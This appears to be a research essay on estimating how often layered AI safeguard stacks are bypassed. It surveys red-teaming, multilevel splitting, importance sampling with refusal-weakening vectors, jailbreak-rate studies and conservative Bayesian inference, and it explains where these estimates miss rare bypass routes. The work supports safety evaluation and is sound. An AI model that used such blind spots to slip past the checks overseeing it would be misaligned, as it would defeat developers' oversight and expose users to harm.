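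This method still has the sampling problem. If all ten red-teamers need more than 100 hours, up to 26% of similar people could still need less, according to the zero-failure formula. Clymer and colleagues answer that the red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices they stand for, with at least equal resources and large rewards for success, so that their times underestimate rather than overestimate how long novices would need. That argument doesn't extend to expert attackers. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative.

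The safety case follows the five steps in UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' version, the developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and in which scenario, and then describes the safeguards. The developer next tests them before release, continues to assess them afterwards, and argues in writing that the evidence is sufficient. The ChatGPT agent card includes much of this. It describes the attackers and the safeguards, reports tests of both the layers and the stack, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. But its central requirement, that users "cannot cause severe harm" through the pathways considered, sets no target rate, so no number of tests without a failure would show that the stack had met it.

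In the Astra card, OpenAI again assumes that building a biological weapon takes sustained help, so refusals, blocks and bans can wear an attacker down even if an occasional answer gets through. If that is right, the time a whole campaign takes matters more than the bypass rate per attempt. The argument is weaker for harms that need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make for such harms, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that unfold quickly.

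## Ways to need fewer whole-stack tests

Direct testing needs about 3 million attempts, all blocked, to show that a stack lets through no more than 1 in 1,000,000. Reliability engineers can estimate the rate of such rare failures from far fewer tests, and in 2026 researchers applied several of their methods to language models. These methods need fewer tests because they rely on other information, such as a score for how close an attempt came to succeeding, or the developer's belief about the stack before testing. If that information is wrong, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise.

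### Testing each layer on survivors

Testers can run each layer only on the attempts that got past the earlier layers, instead of on all attempts. By the chain rule, the share of attempts that get past each layer, measured this way, multiply to the whole-stack rate, whether or not the layers are independent. For the example stack with overlapping failures, testers would measure 5%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to the correct 1%.

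Multiplying two 95% upper confidence bounds doesn't give a 95% bound on the product, because either of them may be too low. The developer can deal with this by splitting the total error allowance of 5%, giving each bound 2.5%. The chance that at least one bound is too low is then at most 5%, and if neither is, their product lies above the true whole-stack rate.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 attempts, the first layer lets through 300 of them (1%), and the later layers stop all 300. The upper bounds are 1.12% for the first layer and 1.22% for the rest of the stack, and multiplying them gives a bound of about 1.4 in 10,000 for the whole stack. But the developer has also run 30,000 attempts on the assembled stack without a bypass, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 for those. Splitting the 5% error allowance unevenly, with 1% for the first layer and 4% for the rest, only reduces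 the multiplied bound to 1.2 in 10,000.

Testing on survivors therefore still takes 30,000 attempts, but it reduces the work per attempt, because only 300 reach the later layers and only their answers need grading. If the classifier costs a tenth of a cent per attempt, and the model's answer and an expert's grading together cost a dollar, the series costs $330. Sending all 30,000 attempts through the model and the expert would cost about $30,000.

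To reduce the number of attempts too, the developer needs more survivors than sampling from the attack distribution produces. Rewording each of the 300 survivors ten times would give 3,000 prompts, but the developer wouldn't know how often such prompts occur among real survivors. Multilevel splitting also creates new attempts from old ones, but it keeps track of that frequency.

### Multilevel splitting

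The method needs a score for how close each attempt came to a bypass, such as a guard model's rating of how harmful the answer is. The tester draws 1,000 attempts from the attack distribution, scores them and keeps the best 100. The lowest score among those 100 becomes the first threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 to produce new attempts, rejecting any change that scores below the threshold. Once there are 1,000 attempts above it, the tester again keeps the best 100, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the score of an actual bypass. About 10% of attempts pass each level, so if six levels are needed, the estimated bypass rate is 0.1^6, or 1 in 1,000,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have used one version, subset simulation, for over two decades to estimate how reliable structures are.

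This applies the chain rule again, to levels of a score instead of safeguards. The product is right only if the new attempts at each level follow the original distribution, restricted to attempts that scored that high. The tester therefore needs an explicit attack distribution and must accept or reject changes to attempts by a rule that preserves it. Asking a language model to improve the prompts would find bypasses faster, but the product would no longer estimate the bypass rate for that distribution.

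If the samples at each level are independent, the squared relative error of a level with pass rate p and N samples is (1 − p)/(pN). The levels' errors roughly add up, so six levels with 1,000 samples each give

relative error = √(6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)) = √0.054 = 23%

For an event with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, direct sampling needs about 18.5 million attempts to match the precision of these 6,000 samples, or about 3,000 times as many.

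Real samples are not independent, because the 1,000 attempts at each later level descend from only 100 parents. If they are only as informative as 250 independent attempts, the relative error rises to 43%, which is still good for so few tests. Missing a route to failure does more harm. Suppose half of all bypasses come from wording that becomes gradually more persuasive, and half from prompts in a rare language that score no better than hopeless attempts until they succeed. The first threshold will usually eliminate the rare-language prompts, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. Repeating the procedure gives much the same answer, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the estimate is right. If nine tenths of bypasses come from the rare-language prompts, the estimate is ten times too low.

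Splitting is unbiased in the ideal case, so the occasional run that catches the hidden route gives an estimate high enough to offset the runs that miss it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give an example of how little this helps someone who makes only one run. They split half-written answers, copying the promising ones and dividing each answer's probability among its copies. They were estimating the probability that a small model would continue a children's story with something toxic, which direct sampling put at 1.24 in 100,000. When they grouped the half-written answers at random instead of by how promising they were, the average estimate was 2.14 in 100,000, but 91% of runs returned zero.

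In their experiments, splitting's efficiency also depended heavily on the score. Using the toxicity score throughout made splitting less efficient than direct sampling, because a story's first few words reveal little about how toxic it will become. Grouping answers by the model's internal activations at first, and by the toxicity score later, made splitting up to 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, far below the factor of 3,000 in the ideal example.

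### Importance sampling

A tester can also make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Instead of sampling answers from the deployed model, whose distribution is p, the tester samples from an altered model with distribution q, which produces harmful answers more often. The estimate from k samples is

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it is not. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. If the altered model produces an answer 100 times as often as the deployed one, the answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the deployed one can.

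The estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose the deployed model gives a harmful answer by route A once in 1,000,000 attempts and by route B nine times in 1,000,000, for a total rate of 1 in 100,000. The altered model takes route A half the time but route B only once in 1,000,000. Among 1,000 samples, about 500 are harmful answers by route A, each with a weight of 0.000002, and there is a 99.9% chance that none are by route B. The estimate is then 1 in 1,000,000 with an apparent relative error of 3%, when the true rate is ten times higher. About one run in a thousand includes route B, and its estimate is about 900 times the true rate.

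An ordinary run doesn't reveal the problem, because all the observed weights are equal, which testers usually take as a sign of a good estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that such checks fail because the altered model rarely produces the answers with the largest weights, so a sample is likely to miss them. They also warn about judging estimators by average squared relative error, on which an estimate of zero scores 1 and an estimate ten times too high scores 81. Direct sampling with 1,000 attempts would score about 1,000 for a one-in-a-million event, so a program that always answered zero would appear much better.

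Liu and colleagues produced this kind of underestimate in an experiment. They built importance samplers for stories above a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the old samples. The two importance-sampling methods gave estimates 58% and 61% too low because their altered distributions had undersampled the milder stories that now counted. Splitting with the activation-based grouping was within about 2% because it had sampled from the original model. A developer who widens the definition of a bypass after testing would see the same difference between the methods.

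### Rare outputs of single models

In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues published *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, an importance-sampling study. They first showed that models that look safe often aren't when someone repeats a request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

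Angell and colleagues made harmful answers common by adding a refusal-weakening vector to the model's activations. They tuned the altered model to stay close to the original, for instance by switching back to the original after the opening words. Across five open-weight models, the estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000. They excluded every request for which 10,000 direct samples had contained no harmful answers, so the comparison can't show how well the method works on rarer answers.

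The estimates also varied with wording. Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in 8 million, but for one of 25 plain rewordings it was 28%. A precise rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the same request worded differently, and an even worse guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the wording.

In an October paper, Liu and colleagues compared the April method with splitting on jailbreak requests to the same Llama model, using 1,024 samples for each. For requests about illegal goods, 10,000 direct samples gave a harmful-answer rate of 0.25%. Splitting gave 0.31%, the April method gave 0.57%, and a third method found no harmful answers. Splitting's result is within the margin of error of the direct estimate, which is based on only about 25 harmful answers.

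Harmful answers much rarer than this are hard to study because nobody knows their true rate. Two groups therefore chose simpler events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a particular word the model's top prediction. It uses tiny models and reference rates from about 4.3 billion inputs. For the rarest words, importance samplers that searched through text often found no suitable input and returned zero. Splitting applied to the model's activations avoided this, but some of its estimates were far too low because the distribution it sampled didn't match the real activations. Another method usually overestimated the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error does more harm, and for a safety claim an overestimate is clearly preferable.

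In September, Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of events as rare as 1 in a billion. They trained an altered copy of the model for each of 319 events, most of them the appearance of a given word in a text of up to 50 tokens. For such events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method typically needed thousands of times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. But when the event was the appearance of three words in any order, the method reduced computing by at most a factor of 11, and direct sampling needed less computing for the more common combinations. Help with a weapon can take far more forms than three words can, so I expect the larger reductions not to carry over.

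### From single models to stacks

Three more studies estimate rates over a population of prompts, which is closer to what a developer needs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026) uses a method that learns which inputs a model is likely to get wrong and samples more of those. The relative standard error was about 1% for error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

In June, Wang and colleagues used splitting to estimate how often a simulated population of users, a small fraction of them attackers, would obtain a jailbreak. They scored prompts using the activations of a guard model, Llama Guard 3. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison can't confirm that the method is that accurate. The method estimates how often prompts score highly, then corrects for the difference between a high score and a real jailbreak. This correction requires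 labelled examples of jailbreaks, which a stack with no known bypasses can't provide.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) used splitting to estimate how often models give extremely long answers. The method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on commercial models. The prompts were 40-token strings that a small model generated from random numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, exceeded 20,000 tokens on about 1 prompt in 3,000, an estimate that took 3,700 prompts. Using a different small model changed the rates for open-weight models by up to a factor of 100, so the paper's rates don't describe ordinary use.

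Most of this research measures rare outputs of a single model, but the Claude tests also included a safeguard, the provider's filter. It blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% by the fourth level, because splitting selected for prompts that got past it. So splitting can be run against a live filter. However, the event tested was an overlong answer, and the study didn't estimate how often harmful content gets out.

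A developer could extend importance sampling to a stack by setting h(x) to 1 only if an answer is harmful and passes every check. Any check that reads activations would have to use the original model's activations on the same text, since the altered model's differ. But an altered model without refusals tends to answer bluntly, and the output check catches blunt answers. If real bypasses are mostly disguised answers that the altered model seldom writes, they correspond to route B in the earlier example, and the estimate will probably be too low.

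Splitting is difficult for outside testers because a near miss and a hopeless attempt often end in the same refusal, so they can't score the two differently. The developer can score attempts by how close each classifier came to letting them through.

### Extrapolating from the observed tail

Even when the rates for tested requests are precise, the rates for untested requests remain unknown. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues estimates them with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the pattern among the largest values in a sample.

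Suppose that of 1,000 test requests, 100 have a success probability above 1 in 1,000,000, ten above 1 in 100,000 and one above 1 in 10,000. Requests become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in probability. If the pattern continues, 1 request in 100,000 succeeds more than 1% of the time, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

The forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data. If a rare kind of request always succeeds but is missing from the sample, the other requests give a smooth but misleading curve.

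The method also needs a success probability for each test request. According to Angell and colleagues, sampling took too much compute for Jones and colleagues, who instead used the probability of one fixed, handwritten output. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They estimated the risk of 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, then used those estimates to predict the worst cases among the rest quite accurately. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests, which made this easier than forecasting the risk of new requests.

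### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer may have good reason to think a stack is safe before testing it, and a Bayesian calculation can take that into account. But the calculation needs a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a distribution for its convenient shape adds assumptions the assessor may not hold.

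Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior, which is a statement the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The calculation then gives the most pessimistic result across all priors that fit the statement. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits Bishop and colleagues with developing the method for safety-critical software, and cites Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) among the arguments for partial priors.

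Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the low rate it refers to, and t the target rate. For a series of n clean tests, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove implies that the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above t. A stack just above the target is the hardest kind of bad stack to detect. The confidence that the stack meets its target is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n]

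With θ at 90%, ε at 1 in 100,000 and t at 1 in 1,000, this method takes 755 clean tests to reach 95% confidence, while the zero-failure test takes 2,995.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4,373 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

Most of the confidence comes from the prior. A stack with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 47% chance of passing all 755 tests, so passing them all only about doubles the odds that the stack is good, from 9:1 to 19:1. Someone who rejects the prior therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion.

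A single bypass can eliminate the reduction in tests. If the prior allows a bypass rate of zero, the worst case puts the whole 90% on that rate. The bypass rules it out, so the confidence drops to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming a minimum bypass rate. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000,000, one bypass raises the number of tests required to 7,660, compared with 4,742 under the Clopper-Pearson method.

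The assessor can make the result less pessimistic by specifying more of the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the prior becomes fully specified. The formula assumes independent tests, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

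### Whether a composed estimate can justify the prior

Three layers that each let through 1% give a composed estimate of 1 in 1,000,000. To claim with 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the developer must be 90% sure that overlapping failures raise it by no more than about a factor of ten. Patil's figure for shared causes implies that they could raise it by a factor of 1,500.

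Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence in a system on the share of similar systems that later proved as good as their developers had believed. If all eight earlier stacks had done so, a uniform prior would give 90% confidence in the ninth. However, confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests per stack, or 2.4 million for all eight, and the ninth stack would still have to resemble them. The existing comparisons between composed and measured rates come from much weaker stacks.

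A composed estimate might justify a 50% prior, but the table shows that this saves only 22 tests. A layer simple enough to verify is a better source of high prior confidence. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues point to safety subsystems that only have to bring the vehicle to a stop and may not need machine learning. A permission rule could serve the same purpose where it covers the harm in question. Tests used to form the prior can't also count toward the 755.

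### Keeping old results when one layer changes

Records of how each layer performed on survivors can save a lot of testing after an update. Suppose the developer of the example stack has run 10,000 attempts, and 200 of them got past the input check and refusal training, as in the case with overlapping failures. The developer then replaces the output check. Running the new check on the 200 stored answers measures its bypass rate on survivors, and the earlier conditional rates still apply. If it stops all 200, the developer can put an upper bound of about 4 in 10,000 on the whole-stack bypass rate without running any new attempts.

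This works only if the developer didn't use those answers to build the new check. The bound applies to the old attack distribution, not to attackers who adapt to the update. The method also works best for the last layer, because a new input check may let through attempts that the old one blocked, and the later layers never ran on those. The developer can run the later layers in the background on blocked attempts too, which takes more compute but makes the records usable with any input check.

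Replacing the main model invalidates more of the records. When Alotaibi and Ahmed moved from Vicuna to Llama 2, request difficulty could explain only about half as large a share of the overlap between safeguards. The aggregator had lowered attack success on Vicuna but did not on Llama 2, even with identical prompts.

Old whole-stack results can also support a prior for the new version. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to changed systems by letting the assessor state partial beliefs about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. In a simple version, a developer is 95% confident that the old stack's rate was at most 1 in 2,000, and 95% confident that the update made it no worse. The two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that the new rate is at most 1 in 2,000. By the formula above, 1,494 clean tests of the new stack,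 about half the usual number, then give 95% confidence that its rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

This works only if the old evidence supports a rate below the target. If it supports only the target rate of 1 in 1,000, the worst-case prior puts the good stacks exactly at the target and the bad ones just above it. Testing can't distinguish the two, so the confidence stays at 90% however many clean tests the developer runs.
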